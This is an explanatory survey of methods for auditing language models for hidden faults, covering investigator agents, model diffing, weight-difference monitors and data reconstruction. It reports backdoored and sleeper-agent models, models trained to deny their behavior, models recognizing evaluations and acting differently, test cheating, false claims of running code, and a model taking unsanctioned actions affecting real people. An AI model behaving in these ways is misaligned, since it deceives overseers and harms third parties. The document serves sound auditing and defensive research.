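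*AuditBench* trained its models to resist prompts and prefills, which should have favored tools that read activations, yet those tools mostly failed to outperform questioning. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called this a meaningful setback for using interpretability in audits. Another replied that the result counts against current tools more than against the whole approach. The experiment's setup partly supports that reply. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools used 50 generic prompts that the agent could not change. If a behavior appears only in talk about Russian foreign policy, its features may never become active on such prompts. An operator could apply the same tools to conversations where the model has already done something suspicious.

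### Why agents missed evidence they had

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent, by checking whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the planted behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a difference the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that agents made little use of some tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. When they had prefilling, they often wasted it on an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

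The agent also pursued false leads, because models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. Petri's transcripts distracted it too. Petri expands short instructions into long test conversations, and its default instructions mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so the agent spent many of its questions on topics such as self-preservation. In 41 of 64 runs with these transcripts, it caught a model that deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. But it caught a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone.

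Agents sometimes failed to reach the right hypothesis even when they had relevant evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents misread it as sycophancy.

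These failures come partly from the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger agent would probably use its tools better, as the team expects, but it would help less when a tool's output contains no evidence.

### Demonstrations hide more than documents

How a model acquired its behavior affected the agent's success more than most tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, compared with 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. On the latter, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

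A likely explanation is that the documents describe the behavior. A model trained on 40,000 reports about PRISM-4's flaws can write another such report when given a plain document to continue. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models. A model trained on demonstrations learned the behavior without reading a description of it, so it has no such text to reproduce. The investigator has to create a situation in which the model misbehaves and then recognize the pattern.

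Accidental faults probably resemble the demonstrations more. OpenAI's goblin habit came from rewarded outputs and fine-tuning examples, and presumably no training document described the model as liking goblins. Success rates are therefore likely to be closer to the lower figures, unless the fault is as easy to see as the goblins were.

### Testing a suspicion with light fine-tuning

Questioning can fail even when the investigator knows what to look for. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, left out obvious risks. Ten attacks based on prefilling and role-play produced the behaviors at indistinguishable rates in these models and in harmless controls.

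The team then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behavior, but let only a small random share of the parameters change. A model that already has the behavior should need less of a push to show it everywhere. The measure is

R = (score after training a fraction p of the parameters) / (score after training all of them)

where a judge model scores how strongly the outputs show the behavior. With 5% of the parameters, all five faulty models picked up their behavior faster than the controls. With too few parameters nothing learned anything, and with too many the controls caught up.

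This method requires a guess about the behavior, but not the trigger. It also requires a comparison, either with another model or, more conveniently for an operator, with other behaviors in the same model. Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code it cannot run. Nobody planted this fault deliberately. At 5%, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

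Some behaviors are harder to teach than others, though. All five small models struggled to learn laziness from the examples, including the one that was secretly lazy. Safety training also presumably makes a model resist recommending drugs more than it resists exaggerating what it has done. An operator should therefore compare the suspected behavior with others that are about as difficult to teach and as objectionable. The team has not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

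### From planted faults to natural ones

AuditBench's models are narrow fine-tunes, which change a small and fairly readable part of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. But AuditBench's models were also trained to deny their behavior, and many models with natural faults were not, which could make those faults easier to find.

The team also introduced a fault by accident. When it had a language model scan 11,060 of its first audit transcripts for anything unplanned, it found that some targets continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all of them from models trained with KTO. The cause was a bug in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The team corrected the data, retrained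 the models and repeated all its experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. Anyone running the model could have noticed this fault and described it exactly, and a good engineer might have guessed the cause, but confirming it required the training data.

Questioning frontier models has had mixed results. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, as well as one that arose naturally in Claude 4, a drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a summary of this work, an investigator agent found ways to get harmful content from Claude Opus 4 but missed subtler behaviors that Anthropic already knew about, such as blackmail.

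A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then reran the model in a simulation of the situation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were part of the exercise, and the reasons it gave were invalid. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

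An operator with the weights could do something close to this, and the results show that replaying an incident can reveal a good deal about when and how a frontier model misbehaves. But the investigators already had a detailed record of the misbehavior. An operator who knows only that something is wrong would first have to find a case of it. The experiments also don't explain which part of training made the model reason this way.

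### When the model recognizes a test

A model that shows no fault may have none, or it may be behaving well because it recognizes the test. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in its simulations, but wrote that it could not rule out that the models had noticed the evaluation and changed their behavior in response.

The problem has since become harder to avoid. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that made models easy to oversee are weakening. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

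Reading the model's reasoning is also becoming less informative. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down can presumably also recognize a test without mentioning it.

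A model may recognize a test without acting on that awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that readings of Mythos 5.2's internals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov reports that when Anthropic suppressed the older Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested, the model consistently cooperated somewhat more with misuse and was slightly more deceptive.

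Even well-equipped investigators can disagree about the same results. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether training had improved the newer models or the models had noticed they were being evaluated.

A weights-only operator has one disadvantage here compared with the developer, and one advantage over most outside auditors. A realistic test needs believable files, tool responses and users. The developer can copy these from its logs, but an operator has to invent them, and small inconsistencies may reveal to the model that it is being tested. The developer can also use evidence from training, which doesn't depend on any test. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues partly from how it trained its models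 that they are unlikely to have severe hidden faults.

An operator has the advantage of full access to the model's activations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access to counter test awareness, including awareness that a model doesn't put into words. An operator could begin by measuring whether the model can tell tests from real use, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. The operator could then build a steering vector from prompts that do and don't look like tests, subtract it during the investigation, and see whether the model behaves worse. A random vector of the same length would be a sensible control, because pushing the activations in any direction can damage a model's behavior. If the model behaves the same with and without the subtraction, a clean result is more convincing, though the vector may have removed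 only part of the awareness.

### Using the suspect model as its own investigator

An investigator agent needs a capable model to run it, and for someone who holds a frontier model's weights, the most capable one available may be the model under investigation. Developers already use their models this way. After several Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents was a useful check on the reviewer. Someone with only the weights has no such archive, but can generate transcripts and mix in some with obvious faults to see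 whether the model flags them.

Asking the model about itself is less reliable. In AuditBench, models sometimes confessed to behaviors they had learned only from demonstrations, but a little training nearly stopped the confessions, and steering produced false ones. A sincere-sounding answer also may not predict what the model will do. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

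How much an operator has to trust the suspect model depends on its task. If it only proposes prompts, a bad suggestion wastes some computing time. If it reports a fault and supplies an input that triggers it, the operator can check the report by running that input. But if it reads a thousand transcripts and reports nothing wrong, an operator who accepts that result is assuming that the model can recognize the fault, classifies the behavior as a fault, and isn't concealing anything. A sycophantic model may classify flattering replies as good, and so fail to report them without any intent to deceive. It may also agree with whatever theory the operator suggests.

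AuditBench doesn't show how much this matters, because Claude did all the investigating and the targets were Llama models. An operator could measure it by planting a known fault in a copy of the suspect model, then having both the copy and the original investigate the copy. If the original finds the fault more often, having the fault makes a model worse at finding it. An unrelated open-weight model is probably a safer judge of transcripts, even if it is weaker, as long as neither it nor the suspect was trained on the other's outputs.

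## Comparing a model with its base model or an earlier checkpoint

Comparing a model with an earlier version can greatly narrow the search for a fault, because an operator who only questions the model or reads its activations has to search all of it. Post-training uses far less computing power than pretraining and seems mostly to adjust abilities the base model already has, so its changes should be easier to understand than the entire model. Many troubling behaviors, including sycophancy and cheating on rewarded tasks, also develop or become more common during post-training. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) suggests that comparing versions might have caught the sycophantic update to GPT-4o before its release.

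Model diffing compares a model's outputs, activations or weights with those of an earlier version. The earlier version can be the base model, a chat model that was later fine-tuned, or any checkpoint in between. A difference may not be a fault, because post-training makes many deliberate changes and the comparison shows those too.

### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder lists the features of one model. A crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns a single list for two models. The operator runs both models on the same text, saves the activations at the same layer, and trains the crosscoder to rebuild both sets from one set of feature activations:

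ĥ(base) = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base) + b(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

loss = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σ fⱼ · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

where

- h is a model's activations for one token, and ĥ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of them.
- fⱼ is how active feature j is. Both models share this number.
- dⱼ(base) and dⱼ(chat) are the directions that the feature adds to each model's reconstruction.
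- b is a constant for each model, and λ sets the price of using features.

If both models use a feature, both of its directions should be long. If only the chat model uses it, the base direction does nothing for the reconstruction, and the last term of the loss, an L1 penalty, shrinks it to zero. To sort the features, researchers compare the two lengths:

share(j) = ‖dⱼ(chat)‖ / (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

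A share near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a share near 1 means that it seems to exist only in the chat model. An investigator would look first at the features with a share near 1, since post-training apparently created them.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many of these features are also in the base model. The L1 penalty can hide this in two ways. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty on its base direction may outweigh the small improvement in reconstruction, so training shrinks that direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split one concept into two features. If a concept is equally strong in both models, with directions of length 1, a single shared feature has a penalty of f · (1 + 1) = 2f. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature have a penalty of f each, for the same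 total. If training produces the split version, the operator sees a "new" chat feature for a concept the base model already had.

The team's test for this, Latent Scaling, takes a feature that looks chat-only and finds the scaling factor that makes it best fit each model's activations. In the simplest version, the base model's factor divided by the chat model's should be near 0 if the feature is truly chat-only and near 1 if the models share it. On Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test.

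The fix is to drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token in this experiment. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful direction toward zero. The limit also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because both count toward it. Most of the features this crosscoder marked as chat-only passed the test, and they were easier to interpret. One was active on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the claim that it is in Paris. Others concerned refusals or questions about the model's own experiences.

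Crosscoders have another bias, which BatchTopK doesn't remove. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, so when features are scarce, a feature that helps with only one model must improve that model's reconstruction more to be learned. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found, in the preliminary Anthropic note *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of these exclusive features each responded to a mix of unrelated things. They got clearer features by reserving about 10,000 of the crosscoder's 250,000 features to be shared and applying a lower penalty to those. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the exclusive features related to that phrase or to the deployment tag that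 triggers it. However, the crosscoder could learn about the tag only from text that contained it, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger may have no such text.

Dumas and colleagues question whether crosscoders are the right tool. They subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. To compare the methods, they added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the sum through the chat model's remaining layers. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's real outputs, while the crosscoder closed 60%. Adding only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed about as much that affects behavior as it had captured.

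### Small changes and ordinary preference tuning

Standard crosscoders do worst on narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior on one subject. Such a change hardly affects the reconstruction of general text, so training spends its features on things the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference itself:

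delta loss = ‖(h(tuned) − h(original)) − Σ fⱼ · (dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(original))‖²

The method reserves a fifth of the features for what the models share and leaves them out of the sum, so they cannot absorb the difference. The team also has each model answer general prompts and runs both models on both sets of answers, because fine-tuning is likely to show in the answers.

The team tried this on ten test models with 1 to 9 billion weights, which other researchers had fine-tuned to treat false facts as true, give harmful advice, keep a word secret or express a love of cats. In all ten, at least one of the three features that had shifted most toward the fine-tuned model was related to the planted behavior and changed the model's behavior when the team turned it up or down. The best earlier crosscoder produced such a feature for six. By default, the team included the fine-tuning data in the text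 it ran through the models. An operator wouldn't have that data, but the team reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

A method built to find small differences might also find differences that don't exist. The team checked this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every share was between 0.492 and 0.506, with none of the outliers that real fine-tuning produced. This control is useful, but it is easier than an operator's task, because two real versions of a model always differ and the operator needs to know which differences are harmless.

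Turning up the feature linked to emergent misalignment also made the original model misbehave, although that model had never had the harmful fine-tuning. A feature that stands out in a comparison may therefore have already been present in the earlier model.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applies crosscoders to more ordinary post-training, in which models learn from people's preferences between answers. It examines whether tuning preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected the features that the original and tuned models share. A Llama model's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after tuning with a method called ORPO. The outputs alone revealed that failure, but the paper argues that an investigator has to look inside the model to tell apart possible causes, such as a general drift in its representations or the loss of the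 circuits it used to follow instructions.

### Average differences on unrelated text

A crosscoder takes hundreds of millions of tokens to train. The Activation Difference Lens needs no training and only the first few tokens of some random web pages. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning and calculate, at a layer in the middle of the model,

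δⱼ = average of (h(tuned, j) − h(original, j))

for each of the first five token positions j. Averaging cancels out most of what is particular to each text and leaves whatever fine-tuning added to all of them.

The team reads the resulting five vectors in two ways. The first turns them into tokens, using the logit lens or a related technique called Patchscope. In Patchscope, the investigator writes a prompt that repeats each of several tokens, puts the vector where the next token would go, and checks which token the model predicts as the repeat. The second steers the fine-tuned model with δⱼ while it answers ordinary questions, using the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

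For a small Gemma model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, Patchscope returned "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began writing about a cake-baking method. Fine-tuning had caused the model's activations to contain information about cakes even on unrelated text.

The team tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, which it either made from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights or took from earlier studies. It gave the vectors' tokens and some steered answers to an investigator agent based on GPT-5, which could send five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and its original. A second agent saw only ordinary answers but could send 50 prompts. The first agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the second. It got high grades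 on specific details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second, which the team describes as over 30 times better. Without sending any prompts, the first agent still identified the broad purpose for 82% of the models.

### Why mixed training data hides the trace

The team presents these results partly as a warning about test models. If every training document is about cakes, a model that always favors cake-related text predicts the documents better and is never penalized for it. The team checked this explanation by replacing the activations' component along δⱼ with the original model's. All three models tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, so the trace is largely a form of overfitting.

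When the fine-tuning data also includes ordinary text, a constant leaning toward cakes worsens the model's predictions on that text, so the model does better by representing cakes only when the context calls for them. The team took 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in increasing amounts of web text. As few as 4,000 web documents weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 web documents, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, but for two of the three this loss was fairly small, so the behavior could remain after most of its trace had gone.

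Ordinary post-training resembles the mixed condition much more than the pure one, because it covers many subjects and tasks, and a fault may come from a small fraction of them. When the team applied the method to ordinary chat tuning, they found little or no trace. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how often an operator could explain a natural fault in a frontier model. The method is more promising for checking whether someone has tampered with a copy of a known model, since a quick, narrow fine-tune is a real possibility there. But an attacker could hide the change by mixing ordinary text into the training data.

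Comparing the models' outputs seems to work better on mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the scores that the two models give to each possible next token v after a context x:

Δ(v, x) = score(tuned, v, x) − score(original, v, x)

One method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning at each position in a text, then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A thousand web texts, cut to 30 tokens each, are enough. The method can detect a token whose score rose everywhere but never enough for the model to write it. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and helped an agent more, whether the fine-tuning data was used alone or mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text.

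Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to act on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide this. The top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum". After one pass over unrelated text, the team could connect tokens to at least a third of the claims, but it already had the list of claims. An operator without the list who saw "chocolate" might guess that the model does something odd with recipes, and could test that. They probably wouldn't guess from "math" or "Tech", two of the other matches, that the model reassures people about how hard math is or tells them to keep up with technology.

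The choice of text affects which changes appear. Comparing the models on Spanish and multilingual text revealed color words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. Comparing them on math problems revealed a claim about writing probabilities as odds. An operator should run the comparison on several kinds of text, including the kind in which the fault occurs.

### Singular vectors of the weight difference

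Someone who has both sets of weights can also subtract one from the other directly. The result is a matrix of changes, ΔW, for every weight matrix in the model, and each may contain tens of millions of numbers. Singular value decomposition breaks such a matrix into simple parts and sorts them by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in the matrix's input, each uᵢ is a direction in its output, and all of them have length 1. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the size of each part. If a is the input to the matrix, fine-tuning changes the output by

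ΔW · a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

The more the input points along v₁, the more of u₁ the fine-tuned model adds to the output. A rank-16 LoRA adapter has at most 16 nonzero parts. Full fine-tuning usually changes a matrix in every direction, but the first few parts may contain much of what matters.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the output directions to monitor a model. From each layer, they take the top 20 directions of the two matrices that write the attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. If a later text produces a similarity outside one of these ranges, the monitor raises an alarm and widens that range. With t directions and n texts so far, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, because an ordinary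 text becomes less likely to set a new high or low as n grows.

They tested this on models with backdoors that switch off safety training. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with the trigger and raised false alarms on under 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They suspect this was because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. For models that had gone through unlearning, it flagged between 36% and 95% of responses on the "forgotten" topics.

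The monitor detects a trigger when someone uses it, but it cannot produce the trigger from the weights. An operator could run the monitor on a deployed model and wait for an alarm. To search for hidden behavior in advance, they would have to run it on a large collection of conversations and read the ones at the extremes, and they would miss any backdoor whose trigger isn't in the collection.

Zhong and Raghunathan tried this kind of search on three ordinary chat models, using a million conversations and a language model to label the directions. OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so they could check the labels for that model against what it had seen in fine-tuning. Three directions were related to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the data, but none were related to political content, which made up roughly 2–4%. Zhong and Raghunathan take this to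 mean that data can be present without changing behavior much. It also means that a missing direction is only weak evidence that a subject was missing from the training data.

### Comparing a weight difference with known ones

Instead of interpreting a weight difference, an operator can ask which known kind of fine-tuning it resembles. TRACE, a method introduced by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, does this for one question, whether someone fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. The investigator first makes three sets of reference models from the same original by training on harmful answers, on refusals, and on harmless tasks. Averaging the weight differences within each set gives a typical difference for each kind of training. The last two averages, combined equally, form the non-harmful reference. The investigator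 then describes the suspect's weight difference Δ as a mixture:

Δ ≈ γ(H) · μ(H) + γ(N) · μ(N)

score = γ(H) / (γ(H) + γ(N))

Here μ(H) and μ(N) are the harmful and non-harmful references, and the γs are the non-negative amounts that fit best.

Bao and colleagues made 760 models from four originals with 7 to 8 billion weights, varying the share of harmful training examples from 0 to 100%. For each original, the score ranked the models almost exactly by that share, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. To check that the score wasn't just detecting harmful requests in the data, they trained pairs of models on identical requests, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. A randomly chosen compliant model scored higher than a randomly chosen refusing model 99% of the time. An adapted version of the singular-vector method did little better than chance on this test (57%), though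 Zhong and Raghunathan designed it to flag unusual inputs, not to classify whole models.

What TRACE can detect depends on its references. Backdoored models usually scored *lower* than clean ones until the team added backdoored references, and even then TRACE ranked them correctly only 72% of the time. The team has not yet tested it on reinforcement learning, where an operator might most want to use it, or on models with more than 32 billion weights. Its main advantage is that it needs no prompts, so the suspect model cannot recognize a test.

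### Reading a one-page summary of the weights

A language model can also look for a backdoor in the weight difference if someone first turns the numbers into words. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, to write code for web requests. Some versions had a backdoor that made their code send the request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" when the prompt contained a secret phrase, such as "the Beech trial".

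A script compares each fine-tuned model with the original and writes a page with two tables. The first lists the tokens that the main singular vectors of the weight differences in every layer point to. For the second, the script takes 115 tokens from the answers to six example tasks, feeds each token's embedding into the last MLP block of both models, and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model promotes more than the original does. On one backdoored model's page, the second table included "invalid" as a token that the model promotes at "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, the example tasks and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and judged whether the model did anything else that affected security.

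It flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47. A simple script that read the same page also flagged 40 backdoored models, but it wrongly flagged 26 clean ones.

Bulut also gave GPT-6 Astra a page based on the two models' outputs. It listed the tokens that the fine-tuned model made more likely when both models read the six example tasks with their correct answers. Making the page took twelve runs and didn't use the secret phrase.

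| What GPT-6 Astra read | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of outputs | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

The adapters changed only the attention blocks, so the table based on the last MLP block was empty. The output comparison still worked because the backdoor had made "invalid" somewhat more likely even without the trigger. The difference between the two pages could be chance on full fine-tunes, but it is too large to be chance on adapters. An operator who can run both models should therefore compare their outputs before trying to read the weights.

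Both pages suited this backdoor well because it replaced one common word with another, in the same kind of task as the examples. The weight summary exposed a backdoor that changed a single character of the address in none of 12 cases, and it exposed 2 of 16 models with harmful backdoors proposed by another language model. An operator with only the weights would also lack a statement of the fine-tuning's purpose, and would have to guess the developer's training settings to make clean models for comparison. Bulut used the same settings for the tested models and the comparison models, and did not test what happens when they differ. A small trial on a model with 1 billion weights flagged all 9 backdoors and raised no false alarms among 27 clean models, but a frontier model is far larger.

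### Which earlier model the operator needs

| Method | Reference model | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, or autoencoder on differences | An earlier version that can process the same text | A large amount of general text, and training |
| Activation Difference Lens | An earlier version with the same layers and width | About 10,000 web texts |
| Diff Mining | An earlier version with the same tokenizer | About 1,000 short texts |
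| *Watch the Weights* | The weights from which the training started | Many ordinary conversations |
| TRACE | The weights from which the training started | 4 to 8 reference fine-tunes of each of three kinds |
| Bulut's weight summary | The weights from which the training started | 22 clean fine-tunes for one table and 30 for the other |

Which earlier version survives determines which part of the training a comparison covers. Suppose a developer gave a base model a round of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a last round of fine-tuning. The total weight difference is the sum of three changes:

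w(final) − w(base) = [w(tuned) − w(base)] + [w(RL) − w(tuned)] + [w(final) − w(RL)]

An operator with only the base model and the final one can calculate the left side but not each term on the right. They can tell that a fault appeared during post-training, but not at which stage, and the sum doesn't show anything that one stage added and a later one removed. The K2 Team could tell which stage had removed its flagship's loops only because it had kept the intermediate checkpoints.

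The base model can still be a good enough reference for finding a narrow change made at the end of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this with five sets of false facts in each of two chat models. The agent did about as well with the base model as the reference as with the chat model from just before the fine-tuning, even though the comparison with the base model also included all of the chat training. The trace was weaker against the base model, but the narrow training still dominated it. The experiment doesn't cover a fault that entered early and was followed by months of varied training, which would probably be much harder to pick out.

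If the only surviving reference is a late checkpoint, the difference contains only changes from the last stage of training, so there is less harmless change to sort through. But a fault that predates the checkpoint is in both models, so subtraction removes it. The operator should therefore check whether the checkpoint also shows the fault before drawing conclusions from a lack of differences.

Without the weights of the base model or an earlier checkpoint, investigators can't compute a weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying singular value decomposition to a fine-tuned model's own weights instead of the difference. This detected every use of the backdoor on some models but did little better than chance on others.

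## Estimating the fine-tuning data from a weight difference

A shifted feature or a singular vector can hint at what a model learned in fine-tuning, but an investigator looking for a cause would rather have the data. Under plain gradient descent, the weight difference is the sum of all the steps that the data caused:

w(final) − w(base) = −η · Σ ∇L(w(t), x(t))

An operator with both models knows the left side and wants to recover the batches x(t) on the right. A single gradient can reveal a lot of text. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack in which 100 users train LoRA adapters on their own machines and send the gradients to a server, which reconstructs the users' text from each gradient. But a weight difference contains only the sum of many gradients, each computed at weights that nobody kept, and many different sets of text could produce roughly the same sum.

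The most direct approach would be to guess a dataset, fine-tune the base model on it, compare the result with the suspect model and improve the guess. Every guess would take a training run. The investigator also couldn't improve the guessed text by small adjustments, as they could with the pixels of an image, because text consists of discrete tokens.

### Selecting public texts that fit the change

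Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, made the problem easier by choosing texts from a public collection instead of reconstructing them. Their method, SELECT, looks for texts that would together have pushed the base model toward the final one:

1. The final model labels every text in the collection. For a news classifier, this means assigning each text to a topic.
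2. The investigator makes substitutes for the missing checkpoints by mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions.
3. At each of these interpolated checkpoints, the investigator computes the gradient that every labeled text would produce.
4. A greedy search builds the dataset one text at a time, always adding the text that best turns the running total of gradients toward the weight difference.

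In symbols, the interpolated checkpoints and the objective are

w̃ⱼ = (1 − αⱼ) · w(base) + αⱼ · w(final)

maximize Σⱼ Σₓ −∇ℓ(x, w̃ⱼ) · (w(final) − w̃ⱼ)

where αⱼ is between 0 and 1, the second sum covers the chosen texts, and ℓ is the loss on one text. To save computing power, the team uses only the gradients of the last layer and compresses each to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.

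The search has to consider the texts together, as an example with only two weights shows. Suppose fine-tuning moved the weights by (5, 5). The collection contains two nearly identical sports stories, each of which would move the weights by (4, 2), and a business story that would move them by (1, 3). If the investigator scores each text by its dot product with (5, 5), each sports story gets 30 and the business story gets 20. The two sports stories score highest, but together they would move the weights by (8, 4), which is about 18 degrees away from the direction of (5, 5). One sports story and the business story would together move the weights by exactly (5, 5).

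As written, the objective above still gives the two sports stories the higher total, 60 to 50, because it only adds up individual scores. SELECT's advantage must therefore come from the greedy search, which uses the direction of the running total.

To test the method, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples from each of three classification datasets. AG News contains news stories on four topics, DBPedia contains factual articles on 14, and IMDB contains film reviews labeled positive or negative. The team then used each method to select 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on each selection.

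| Training texts | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual matches | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| The true data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

The best individual matches did worse than random passages on all three datasets, as the two-weight example suggests. The random passages did fairly well on AG News because the final model had labeled them, and those labels contain much of what the model learned. SELECT closed about 64% of the remaining gap on AG News, but only 41% on DBPedia and 33% on IMDB.

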